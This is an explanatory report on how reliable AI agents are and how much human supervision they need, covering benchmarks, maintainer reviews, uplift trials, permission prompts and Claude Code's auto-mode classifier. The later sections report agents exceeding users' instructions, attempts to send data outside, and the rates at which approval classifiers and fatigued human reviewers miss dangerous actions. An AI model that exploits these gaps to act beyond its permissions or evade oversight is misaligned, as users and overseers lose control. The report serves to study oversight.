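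An agent or a checking tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but this rarely helped, and no response fully removed the error. Typically, the agents made a new plan that changed the next action but kept the false belief behind the previous one, so they got stuck again in a slightly different way. Claude judged that restoring the agent's state from just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or the stopping rule, and restarting from that state would have repeated it.

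No person has yet checked Claude's annotations systematically. The larger collection includes human labels for the decisive mistake in each run, which Claude did not use. The step Claude marked as the error's origin was within one step of the human label in 59% of the runs. Where they differed, Claude usually placed the error earlier, often in a plan that already contained the false assumption. Some disagreement is expected, because Claude marked where the error began and the human labels mark the decisive mistake.

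The sample also has limits that better annotation would not fix. It contains only failures, and a run in which an agent noticed the contrary evidence and recovered would probably have succeeded and been left out. The 88% therefore does not show how often agents ignore such evidence in general. Most of the runs were also short, with median lengths of 9 steps for one system and 33 for another. At those lengths, 18% of the way through a run is around step 2 or step 6. In a 318-step run it would be about step 57, but the study has little evidence on runs that long.

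Some failures had little to do with the agents. In 26 of the 58 runs of one system in the original collection, the model provider's content filter stopped the agent in charge. In 25 of those 26 runs, the scaffold then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. A user who saw only the answer could not have known that the run had crashed.

### Success on one attempt and on every attempt

A reliability estimate also has to cover repeated attempts at the same task. The older measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, averaged over tasks. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, the chance that all *k* attempts succeed, also averaged over tasks. Pass@k is useful when a dependable test can pick out a successful attempt, as it sometimes can for code. Pass^k is the relevant measure when every attempt affects a customer.

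If an agent succeeded in *c* of *n* attempts at a task, the estimate of pass^k is the number of ways to choose *k* successful attempts, divided by the number of ways to choose *k* of all *n* attempts. For an agent that succeeded six times out of eight, pass^2 is 15/28, or 54%. Only one of the 28 pairs of attempts consists of two failures, so pass@2 is 27/28, or 96%.

Estimating pass^k as *p*^*k* assumes that every attempt at every task has the same independent chance of success *p*. This estimate can be far too low. On τ-bench, which simulates customer service, GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, which predicts 2% for eight successes in a row. The measured figure was about 25%.

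The formula fails because an agent's chance of success varies from task to task. Near GPT-5's time horizon, METR found a three-way split between tasks the model always completes, never completes and sometimes completes. If GPT-5 has a 50% chance on each task in the last group, its average success rate is 50%. An agent with a 50% chance on every task has the same average, but its results over eight attempts would be very different.

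| Agent | One attempt | At least one of eight | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance on every task | 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| A third always, a third never, a third mixed | 50% | 67% | 33% |

The 33% is somewhat too high, because METR usually makes only about six attempts per task. An agent with a true success rate of 90% on a task would pass all six attempts 53% of the time, and the task would look like one it always completes. But even if the true rate were 90% on every task in that group, pass^8 would be about 14%, still far above 0.4%.

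Other results support the same conclusion. Zhao reports that Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of attempts in METR's data were either all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if attempts were independent. Zhao also cites a calculation by Merlet Echavarría that the ordinary 50% horizon is about 2.3 to 2.4 times as long as the task length at which agents have a 50% chance of succeeding on four out of four attempts. For Opus 4.6, requiring four successes would reduce the horizon from 12 hours to about five.

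*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (Tran-Truong and Le, 2026) recommends routinely calculating the gap between pass^k and *p*^*k* to check whether attempts are independent. A large gap may arise because tasks differ in difficulty or because the attempts share something else, such as a badly worded prompt that makes all of them fail, but the gap alone doesn't identify the cause.

Because attempts at the same task tend to have the same outcome, repeating tasks adds less information than the number of runs suggests. With GPT-5's pattern of successes and failures, six attempts at each of 20 tasks (120 runs) estimate the average success rate about as precisely as one attempt at each of 28 tasks. An employer who wants only the average learns more from trying more tasks than from repeating them. Repeats help show which tasks the agent can be trusted with, but high reliability takes many runs to establish.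 It takes about 300 successes in a row on one task to be 95% confident that the agent fails at it less than 1% of the time.

### Why predictable failures cost less to supervise

Suppose two agents each complete 80 of 100 expense claims. One fails only on the 20 claims in a foreign currency, and the other fails on 20 at random. Filing a claim by hand takes 30 minutes, and reviewing one takes five.

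Once the employer knows the first agent's pattern, a person can file the foreign claims by hand in 10 hours. The rest need little more than an occasional check. With the second agent, someone has to review all 100 claims to find the failed ones, which takes more than eight hours. Filing the 20 failed claims by hand brings the total to about 18 hours, even if the reviewer misses nothing.

Random failures take up a lot of a person's time mainly when the person has to find them, because a second attempt often works. If the second agent retries its 20 failures and succeeds on 16, a person spends an hour and 40 minutes reviewing the new attempts and two hours filing the last four claims, bringing the total to 12 hours. If a dependable automatic test replaced the reviewer, the person would spend only the two hours filing claims, and the second agent would need much less of the person's time than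 the first.

An agent's stated confidence could help a supervisor decide which runs to check. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked agents built on 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, to rate their confidence after each run. The runs came from τ-bench and GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks that involve web research and files. Newer models' average confidence was closer to their actual success rate. But to help a supervisor choose runs to check, confidence must be higher on successful runs than on failed ones. Newer models were generally better at this on τ-bench but not noticeably better on GAIA, where some of the newest did worse than older ones.

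Rabanser and colleagues also ran each task five times and found only modest consistency in every model, with little overall improvement in reliability over two years of releases. Their consistency score for a task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of attempts that succeeded. The score is 1 if all five attempts have the same outcome and 0.36 if four of the five do. An agent that always fails gets a perfect score, so the measure means little without the success rate. Over five attempts, an agent with a 50% chance of success on each would average 0.2.

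Many of the models were also sensitive to wording. Rephrasing an instruction without changing its meaning, such as replacing "cancel my subscription" with "end my plan", could turn a success into a failure. In most models, rephrasing did more harm than deliberately introduced technical faults, such as tools that timed out. An employer who tests an agent five times with the same carefully written instruction may therefore overestimate how reliable it will be when fifty employees each write their own.

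## Testing whether the output can be used without repair

On GitHub, the main site for sharing software projects, developers propose code changes as pull requests. A maintainer, someone responsible for the project, then merges the change or asks for corrections. A change can pass every test and still need corrections because it is badly written or fixes only part of the fault. Someone has to find and fix these problems, so a supervisor learns more from the share of changes that maintainers would merge as they stand than from the share that pass the tests.

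### Maintainers' verdicts on code that passed the tests

For its March 2026 study, METR hired four maintainers from three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified. Two work on scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one on Sphinx (a documentation generator), and one on pytest (a testing tool). They reviewed 296 AI-written changes, covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems. The changes came from Epoch AI's runs of five models, the oldest a mid-2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5.

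The reviews were blind, though the maintainers may sometimes have recognised an agent's style. They reviewed each change on GitHub as they normally would, with two exceptions. The projects' automatic checks could not run on such old versions of the code, so METR told the maintainers that the changes had passed a grader built from tests. The maintainers also had to overlook missing tests, because nobody had asked the agents to write proper ones, and this made the reviews more lenient than real ones.

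Maintainers decide partly by taste, so they will sometimes reject good work. To estimate how often, METR mixed in 47 of the original human-written changes, all of which the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of them. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model whose changes the maintainers accepted for 34% of problems got an adjusted score of 50%. The test scores needed no adjustment, because every human-written change passes the tests.

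On average, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24.2 percentage points below the test score. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. If *A* is the average test score and *M* is the average share of problems for which maintainers accepted the change, then *A* − *M* = 34.9 and *A* − *M*/0.68 = 24.2, so *A* is about 58% and *M* is about 23%.

An employer who relied on the test score would expect 58 usable changes from 100 problems. The maintainers would accept 23, or 33 after the adjustment. The adjusted figure is the fairer measure of the agent's work, but the unadjusted one better reflects the time supervision takes, because a rejected change takes up time even when the reviewer's objection is unreasonable.

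The 68% baseline is also uncertain because it comes from 47 human-written changes. Its margin of error is about 13 points either way, which METR does not include in its confidence intervals. A baseline of 55% would shrink the adjusted gap to about 16 points, and one of 81% would widen it to about 30.

The gap between the models' test scores and the maintainers' judgments remains even when small objections are set aside. The maintainers also rated how close each change was to being ready, and METR recalculated the results, counting any change rated more than 80% ready as a success. About 85% of the human-written changes met that standard, but the models' scores by this measure were still about half their test scores.

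The gap ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest, with Sphinx at 23. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so each project's standards can't be separated from its reviewer's.

METR assumed the maintainers would have rejected every change that failed the tests. Since tests can be too strict, it had the maintainers review 31 failed changes for 27 problems, and they found a valid fix for only one problem. Correcting for this made little difference.

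### Why maintainers sent changes back

For each rejection, the maintainers chose a main reason: the change did not fix the fault, it broke other code, or its code was of poor quality, for example verbose or inconsistent with the project's conventions.

The mix of reasons for failure changed as models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more cases in which it had passed without properly fixing the fault. They accepted few additional solutions from Claude Opus 4, although many more of its failures involved only code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was well behind the Anthropic models. Poor style probably takes less work to repair than an unfixed fault, so a later model could save a supervisor time even if its acceptance rate had hardly risen.

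METR also converted both sets of results into time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 50% horizon was about 50 minutes based on the tests and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. For GPT-5, the figures were 39 minutes and 2 minutes. These are rough estimates because SWE-bench tasks cover a narrow range of lengths, but they suggest that horizons based on automatic grading can be several times too long for someone who needs finished code.

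The evidence that the gap is growing is weaker. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than adjusted acceptance, with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR included only models that led the field at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, and for scikit-learn the gap narrowed.

The study is also limited because it compares agents' first drafts with people's finished work. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, while the human-written changes had already been through review and revision. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. The newest model tested is also more than a year old, so the results may not hold for current models.

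The maintainers also recorded how long each review took and how long they would have needed to write the change themselves. METR's article does not give these times, which are the most important figures for calculating the cost of supervision.

### How long the repairs take

An earlier METR study, the August 2025 *Research Update*, did estimate repair time. It tested an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Each task had taken the projects' maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours, with an average of 1.3 hours. The agent had to deliver a complete change, with tests and documentation.

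The agent passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of runs, with a margin of error of 19 points. METR staff then reviewed 15 of its changes by hand and found that none could be merged as they stood. They estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to repair one.

| Changes | Number | Average repair | Average time by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 4 | 26 minutes | |
| Failed the tests | 11 | about 48 minutes | |
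| All reviewed changes | 15 | 42 minutes | 78 minutes |

The 48-minute figure is calculated from the other two averages. The quickest repair among the four changes that passed would have taken 15 minutes. All four lacked adequate tests, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or type errors, and one got the main function wrong. Apart from errors in the main function, these problems were about as common in the changes that failed, so passing the tests was a poor guide to how much tidying a change still needed.

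On these estimates, starting from the agent's change would have saved 36 minutes of a 78-minute task, not counting the time to write the instruction and review the result. If those two steps took 20 minutes together, the saving would fall to 16 minutes. If they took 40, the maintainer would have finished sooner by writing the code without the agent.

The estimates are rough, as METR says. Its staff, who don't maintain the projects, made them by comparing each change with the finished human version, which a real reviewer wouldn't have. The figures are also for repairs made by a person. Telling an agent that it forgot the documentation takes seconds, but someone then has to review the new version.

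The maintainers in the March study accepted about 39% of the changes that had passed the tests (23 of 58), compared with none in the August study. METR cautions against comparing the two studies directly. The human versions of the August tasks changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the March study, and the August reviewers did not overlook missing tests. Both studies used mature projects with high standards. A company that wanted a small internal tool might accept code that the maintainers of these projects would send back.

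### FrontierCode's test for code worth merging

Repeating reviews like these for every new model would take a lot of maintainers' time. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has tried to build the maintainers' judgment into a grader that can be rerun on each model. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the first version works, and the second version uses largely the same method.

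More than 20 maintainers built tasks from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. They wrote a list of criteria for every task and marked some as blockers, which a change must meet before they would merge it. A change scores zero if it fails any blocker. Otherwise, its score is the combined weight of the criteria it meets, including optional ones such as readability.

Hidden tests check whether the change works, and ordinary build and style commands check that it fits the project. The grader also runs the agent's own tests on the original, faulty code, where they should fail, because tests that pass there don't detect the fault the agent was supposed to fix. Another check limits which files and how many lines the agent may change, and a language model judges qualities such as readability. A language model can also adapt the tests when a good solution uses different names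 from the reference solution, since these mismatches are one of the main causes of unfair failures in SWE-bench.

One task is to write a function that prints every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8's code called the function for the first line of a long warning but sent the remaining lines straight to the error output. The user would see the same text, but if a developer later changed the function to write warnings to a file, only the first line would go there. The change worked, but it scored zero because the maintainer had made this problem a blocker.

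Lu and colleagues say that FrontierCode's rate of false positives (bad solutions that pass) is 81% lower than SWE-bench Pro's. Elsewhere in their post, they describe the 81% as a reduction in all grading errors compared with "other leading benchmarks". The figure comes from the benchmark's builders, and the post gives too little detail to tell which description is right.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes a harder version released in October, with 43% more blockers. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines on average than those in version 1.1. It also puts more weight on requirements that aren't in the instruction. For example, if the user reports a bug in one part of the code and a similar part has the same bug, the agent should fix both.

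FrontierCode's short prompts make it useful for judging how much work it takes to instruct a model, as well as to repair its output. Cognition contrasts these prompts with a Terminal-Bench task that specifies which features to build, which to leave out and how the grader will test the result. Someone delegating that task would first have to write all of this down. A high score on short prompts is therefore more valuable to a busy supervisor than the same score on detailed ones.

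| Model | Version 2.0 | Version 1.1 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

Models that had similar scores on the old version have very different scores on the new one. Claude Fable 5.2 has since scored 49.1%. These scores use each model's best reasoning setting, so a buyer who uses a cheaper setting may get worse results.

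The score is a lower bound on the share of changes that a maintainer could merge. No change can score more than 100%, so a model that scores 49.1% must clear all the blockers in at least 49.1% of its runs. If the changes that cleared them earned 85% of the available weight on average, the share would be about 58%. Roughly half of the runs would still need repair.

FrontierCode does not measure how long those repairs would take. It gives a zero both to the misplaced warning lines, which would take a minute or two to correct, and to a change built on the wrong design, which might have to be rewritten. The agent also gets no comments from a reviewer. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes it working autonomously on a single issue, as in METR's studies.

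### Trials that time the whole job

Review and repair are only part of the time a person spends working with an agent, so a trial can measure the full time by comparing whole tasks done with and without AI. In METR's first such trial, 16 experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The developers used tools from February to June 2025, so the result is now mainly of historical interest. It showed that experienced people could work more slowly with agents that scored well on benchmarks.

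METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks, and published the results in February (METR, 2026). With AI, tasks took an estimated 18% less time for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones. The intervals ran from 38% less to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones, so both include zero.

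METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because some developers and tasks were missing from the trial. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. The pay had also fallen from $150 an hour to $50. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks where AI was not allowed.

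Suppose a developer has six two-hour tasks on which AI saves no time, and four tasks that take ten hours each by hand but two with AI. The whole list takes 52 hours by hand and 20 with AI, a saving of 62%. If the developer submits only the six short tasks, the trial will find no saving.

Agents that work on their own caused a different problem, because developers often did something else while they waited. Suppose a developer spends five minutes giving an agent a task, works on another project for an hour, and then spends 15 minutes reviewing the result. The task took 80 minutes but only 20 minutes of the developer's attention. The 20 minutes is the right figure for supervision cost, but developers told METR that they found it hard to report.

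Even accurate times would not have made the two conditions fully comparable. Some developers said the quality of their code, or the number of tests they wrote, depended on whether they could use AI. Others said they chose different work when they had an agent. In May, a survey by METR (2026) therefore asked about speed and value separately. Someone who uses AI to finish ten minor jobs that were not worth doing before has become faster, but their employer may not have gained much.

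METR thinks it likely that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. In its quarterly summary, METR makes the stronger claim that the new data suggest recent models "cause material acceleration". The more cautious wording fits the intervals better.

One way to avoid the problem of missing tasks is to give everyone the same task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on 30 November 2026, describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active working time to make a model-training script run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup.

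The pilot counted active hours, which avoided the problem of developers doing other work while the agent ran. It also shows that a better model can nearly halve the human time a job takes. But it compared two models only with each other, not with unaided work, and it used a single task whose result is easy to measure. A participant can see at once whether a script runs faster, but has to read an expense claim or a legal document to check it.

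### Review load in companies

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied what happened when companies adopted AI coding tools, using data from the analytics company Jellyfish on 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. They compared early adopters with firms that adopted the tools later or not at all. This comparison gives the effect of adoption only if the groups would have changed in similar ways without the tools.

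After firms adopted agents, lines of code rose by 30% and pull requests by 23%. Finished work, measured by the tasks and projects firms closed in their tracking software, showed no significant increase, and the estimates rule out a rise of more than 12%. Chen and Stratton also found no sign that firms were closing bigger tasks.

They attribute the difference to code review. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. The growth in pull requests would add 23% to reviewers' work if each review took as much of their time as before, and 35% if each took 10% more. Extra code from an agent can therefore require more supervision without giving a company much more finished software.

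*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* finds a similar pattern among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. It reports that three generations of AI tools together raised commits, which are saved changes to code, by 180%, the number of projects by 50%, and releases by 30%. Commit counts are easy to inflate, since a tool can save the same work in more pieces, but the smaller rise in releases is also consistent with people being the bottleneck.

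### Review load in open-source projects

Public pull requests show how maintainers treat agents' work outside a trial, although merge rates are hard to interpret. In *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026), maintainers merged 76.8% of 31,268 agent-written changes and 82.8% of 6,135 human-written ones. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) finds a much larger gap in five repositories where nearly all the agents' changes came from Devin. Maintainers there merged 41% of agent-written changes and 80% of human-written ones.

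More than half of that larger gap has little to do with review, because it comes from changes that nobody other than the author approved. Someone else approved 35% of the agents' changes and 53% of the human-written ones, and projects merged about 95% of the approved changes in both groups. Among unapproved changes, projects merged 61% of the human-written ones and only 12% of the agents', since people often merge their own work without approval. If the rate for unapproved human-written changes had also been 12%, the overall human merge rate would have been about 57%, and the gap would have been 16 points instead of 39.

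The choice of projects can reverse the result. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) examines changes to files that set up servers and networks. Projects merged 78.9% of human-written changes and 87.4% of agent-written changes whose pull requests did not disclose the agent. But within the same repository, and after adjusting for size and date, undisclosed agent changes were merged 4 percentage points less often than human ones, and disclosed agent changes 10.4 points less often.

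In the same data, agents' changes were typically longer than people's, so they may take longer to read. The median was 71 lines for human-written changes, 302 for undisclosed agent changes and 247 for disclosed ones. However, *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* found that agents' changes were smaller than people's across a wider range of projects.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) shows that other agents now do much of the reviewing in repositories that receive both agent-written and human-written changes. About 71% of agent-written changes had a recorded review. Only agents took part in 58% of those reviews, people and agents in 34%, and only people in 8%. For human-written changes, the share with only human reviewers was 25%. Multiplying the 71% by the 42% of reviews that involved people suggests that about 30% of agent-written changes had a recorded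 human review, though maintainers may read code without leaving a comment.

Of the comments people made on agents' work, 26% were instructions to an agent, compared with under 2% of comments on human-written changes. These maintainers continued to supervise agents after the agents had submitted their work.

None of these records show how long a person spent reviewing. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) finds that agents' changes tend to merge sooner than people's, but that changes from four of the five agents studied drew more comments on average. Changes may merge quickly because they are simple or because nobody looked at them closely.

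The time between opening a pull request and approving it is no better as a measure. *Who Approved This?* (2026), a study of a financial technology startup, points out that this interval includes work on the code, because developers often open a pull request before it is ready for review. A change could also wait two days for approval and take ten minutes to read. The records could not show whether the company's two engineers read every changed line, so the study asked them. An employer who wants to measure review time would have to ask reviewers to log their minutes, as METR's maintainers did.

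## Supervising an agent while it works

Reviewing finished work can catch a bad fix before anyone uses it, but it can't stop an email the agent has already sent. People therefore also supervise agents while they work. The main methods differ in how much of a person's time they take and which errors they stop.

| Method | What it costs | Errors it can stop | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
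| Approve every action | A decision for each tool call | A single action that looks wrong | Harm that builds up over several harmless-looking actions |
| Approve only risky actions | A decision for each flagged action | Mistakes in the flagged actions | Mistakes in actions that nobody flagged |
| Watch and interrupt | Attention for as long as the run lasts | Loops, misunderstandings, wrong approaches | Actions that finish before the person reacts |
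| Let the agent ask | Time to find the answer, and the agent's wait | Gaps and ambiguities that the agent notices | False beliefs that the agent does not question |
| Limit the agent's access | Setting up the limits, and the work they rule out | Damage outside the limits | Wrong work inside them |

The timing of a check matters as much as its frequency. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of a later action. An employee might approve a plan to enter a hotel bill in an expense claim without knowing that the agent will type the wrong amount.

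### What approving every action costs

Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 482 tool calls per OSWorld 2.0 task. If a person took ten seconds to approve each call, approving them all would take 80 minutes. With one call per step, the model averaged about 190 calls, which would take 32 minutes to approve. A person takes a median of 96 minutes to do a task by hand, so using the agent and approving every call would save at most 16 minutes in the first setting and 64 in the second, before counting the time to write the instruction and check the result.

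This calculation assumes that every call produces a separate prompt, including calls that only scroll or wait. It also assumes that the person is already at the screen and loses no time switching between the prompts and other work. For simplicity, it compares an average number of calls with a median task time.

Opus 4.8 finished 20.6% of the tasks in the first setting and 18.5% in the second. Including those for failed runs, the approvals take about 6.5 hours per finished task in the first setting and nearly three hours in the second. A person who stopped hopeless runs early would spend less time.

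Approving every call stops saving time once each decision takes 12 seconds with 482 calls, or 30 seconds with 190. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) timed such decisions by asking 80 volunteers to approve or refuse actions by an agent that handled email, documents and purchases. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt and made 12 decisions, half of them about actions that broke the user's instructions. The last two columns below show the median decision time multiplied by the number of calls.

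| What the prompt showed | Median time | Harmful actions approved | Harmless actions approved | 482 calls | 190 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 16.3 s | 55.0% | 91.7% | 131 min | 52 min |
| Description and exact details of the call | 23.4 s | 43.3% | 90.0% | 188 min | 74 min |
| The above, the user's instructions and a full log | 38.6 s | 32.5% | 87.5% | 310 min | 122 min |
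| The same facts, arranged to show the action's consequence | 33.2 s | 24.2% | 85.8% | 267 min | 105 min |

These totals are too high for ordinary computer use, because clicking on a menu needs less thought than deciding whether to allow a file to be sent. They still suggest that ten seconds is too short for a careful decision about an action that matters. People who saw more information made better decisions but took longer. Arranging the facts around the consequence may have helped further, but the 95% interval for the adjusted difference from the plain log runs from 20 points fewer harmful approvals to 4 points more.

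Short prompts work badly partly because the evidence of a problem is often in an earlier step. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable, so a person who sees only the last request has no reason to refuse it.

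### Approving only the risky actions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that only 0.8% of the tool calls made through the company's public API are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a run of 482 calls would contain about four. At 38.6 seconds each, a person reading the full log could review them in under three minutes. The estimate is based on Claude's own reading of individual calls, and the share may be different for desktop work.

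Some products already sort actions by risk. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the rules for OpenAI's Operator agent, which asked users to confirm actions with real-world consequences, required them to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk tasks. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) similarly recommends only logging low-risk navigation and checking it later, but requiring a preview or explicit approval for high-impact actions.

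The saving depends on flagging the right actions, and reviewers disagree about which those are. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026), a language model played three reviewers with different attitudes to risk and classified 125 coding-agent actions. The "pragmatic" reviewer marked 87 as safe, while the "cautious" one marked only 45. Human reviewers might agree more or less than these simulated ones did.

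Users could settle the question by writing rules in advance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action, and a second relied on automatic review by a model. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four consequences: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

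The rules reduced the number of prompts from 18 to an average of 10.9, but total time did not reliably fall once Yan included the time spent setting the rules. The group with rules also blocked a smaller share of the excessive actions, 20 percentage points less than the group that approved everything and 14.5 points less than automatic review.

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most rules left the decision to a later prompt. They usually approved those prompts, and people had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group. The three designs differed in several ways, so the study cannot show why people with rules approved more, but it does show that giving people fewer prompts is not enough to make them refuse the bad ones.

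### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention when people have to approve many actions. Some evidence for it comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which used to ask by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and the company's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%.

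A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness, because most commands are safe. If only 3% of commands deserved a refusal, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97%. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, so they are willing to refuse some requests. But they have more to disagree with in a plan than in a routine command, and may reject a plan because they prefer another approach.

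In an experiment described in the August article, a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for what they believed was an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start, which could explain some of the drop.

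The volunteers in the study by Hossain and colleagues did much better, refusing 45% of harmful actions even with the shortest prompt. But reviewing was their only job, and half of the requests were harmful. Anthropic's testers were doing a coding task and saw one dangerous command among many harmless ones, which is closer to normal work. But the code was not their own, so they may have cared less about damage to it.

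People describe their own habits more favourably. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of software practitioners about permission requests. Of the 107 who answered these questions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster.

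Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the job itself makes agents hard to supervise. The same person has to pursue their own goal and oversee the agent, which produces material faster than anyone can read it. Once the decisions become routine, people make them by habit and find it hard to return to careful thought when an unusual request appears.

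Turan's paper, from June 2026, models what fatigue would do to safety. An automatic guard gives each action a risk score, lets low-scoring actions run and sends the others to a person. The person's reliability, meaning the chance of stopping a dangerous action, is

*r* = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

Here *n* is the number of requests the person has reviewed so far, and *C* is the number they can review before they begin to tire. If *C* is 25, the person is perfectly reliable for the first 25 requests. Their reliability then falls to 60% at the 45th request and 20% at the 65th, and stays at 20% after that.

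The guard is safest when it sends the person a moderate number of actions to review. If it sends too few, dangerous actions run without review, and if it sends too many, the person gets tired and approves the dangerous ones.

| Requests before tiring (*C*) | Safest share to send to the person | Dangerous actions that run at that setting | Dangerous actions that run if the person reviews everything |
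|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In this model, asking a person to approve more actions can make the system less safe. If a person with a capacity of 50 had to approve all 482 calls in a run, their reliability would fall to 20% by the 90th call. If the dangerous calls were spread evenly through the run, the person would stop about a third of them.

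No people took part in the simulation, and the result follows directly from the assumed decline in reliability. Turan acknowledges this and calls for a human study. The percentages are specific to a set of 125 hard cases, two thirds of which Turan labeled dangerous. The simulated reviewer's reliability also never recovers, even after a break.

The experiments with people support only part of the model. Anthropic's testers got worse as the prompts accumulated, but they started at about 17%, far below the perfect score the model assumes for a fresh reviewer. In Yan's study, the people with fewer prompts let more excessive actions through, which is the opposite of what fatigue alone would predict, though eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone.

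### Automatic approval in place of prompts

Anthropic has responded to approval fatigue by having a model make most approval decisions. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have started in this "auto mode". Claude Code can read files, search, and edit inside the project folder without approval, and the user can reverse the edits. A classifier model allows or blocks most other actions, such as shell commands and requests to outside services. It compares each action with the user's request and with a list of dangerous categories, such as destroying data or sending it outside the organisation.

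The classifier works in two stages to limit both delays and false alarms. A quick filter gives a yes-or-no answer, erring towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, the model reasons about it before making a final decision. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the quick filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the two stages together blocked 0.4%, or about two false alarms in a run of 482 calls.

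A blocked action does not normally interrupt the user. The agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

Anthropic has published several measurements of the dangerous actions that the classifier lets through. The second and third rows are for an earlier version, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

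| Test | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|
| The commands shown to the 1,053 testers | 11% |
| 52 real cases in which Claude exceeded its instructions | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside | 5.7% |
| Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, a safety company, after improvements | 7% |

In the direct comparison, the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and the testers refused only six that the classifier allowed. The 17% figure better reflects everyday work, because those actions came from real sessions. It rests on about nine misses, so the true rate could be roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it.

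An outside test found a much higher rate. According to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, researchers gave Claude Code deliberately ambiguous instructions, and 115 of the 142 actions that exceeded the user's permission (81%) went ahead. The test used Sonnet 4.6, before Anthropic made improvements, and its instructions were much vaguer than usual. Still, the result suggests that an employer who relies on automatic approval should say clearly what the agent may change.

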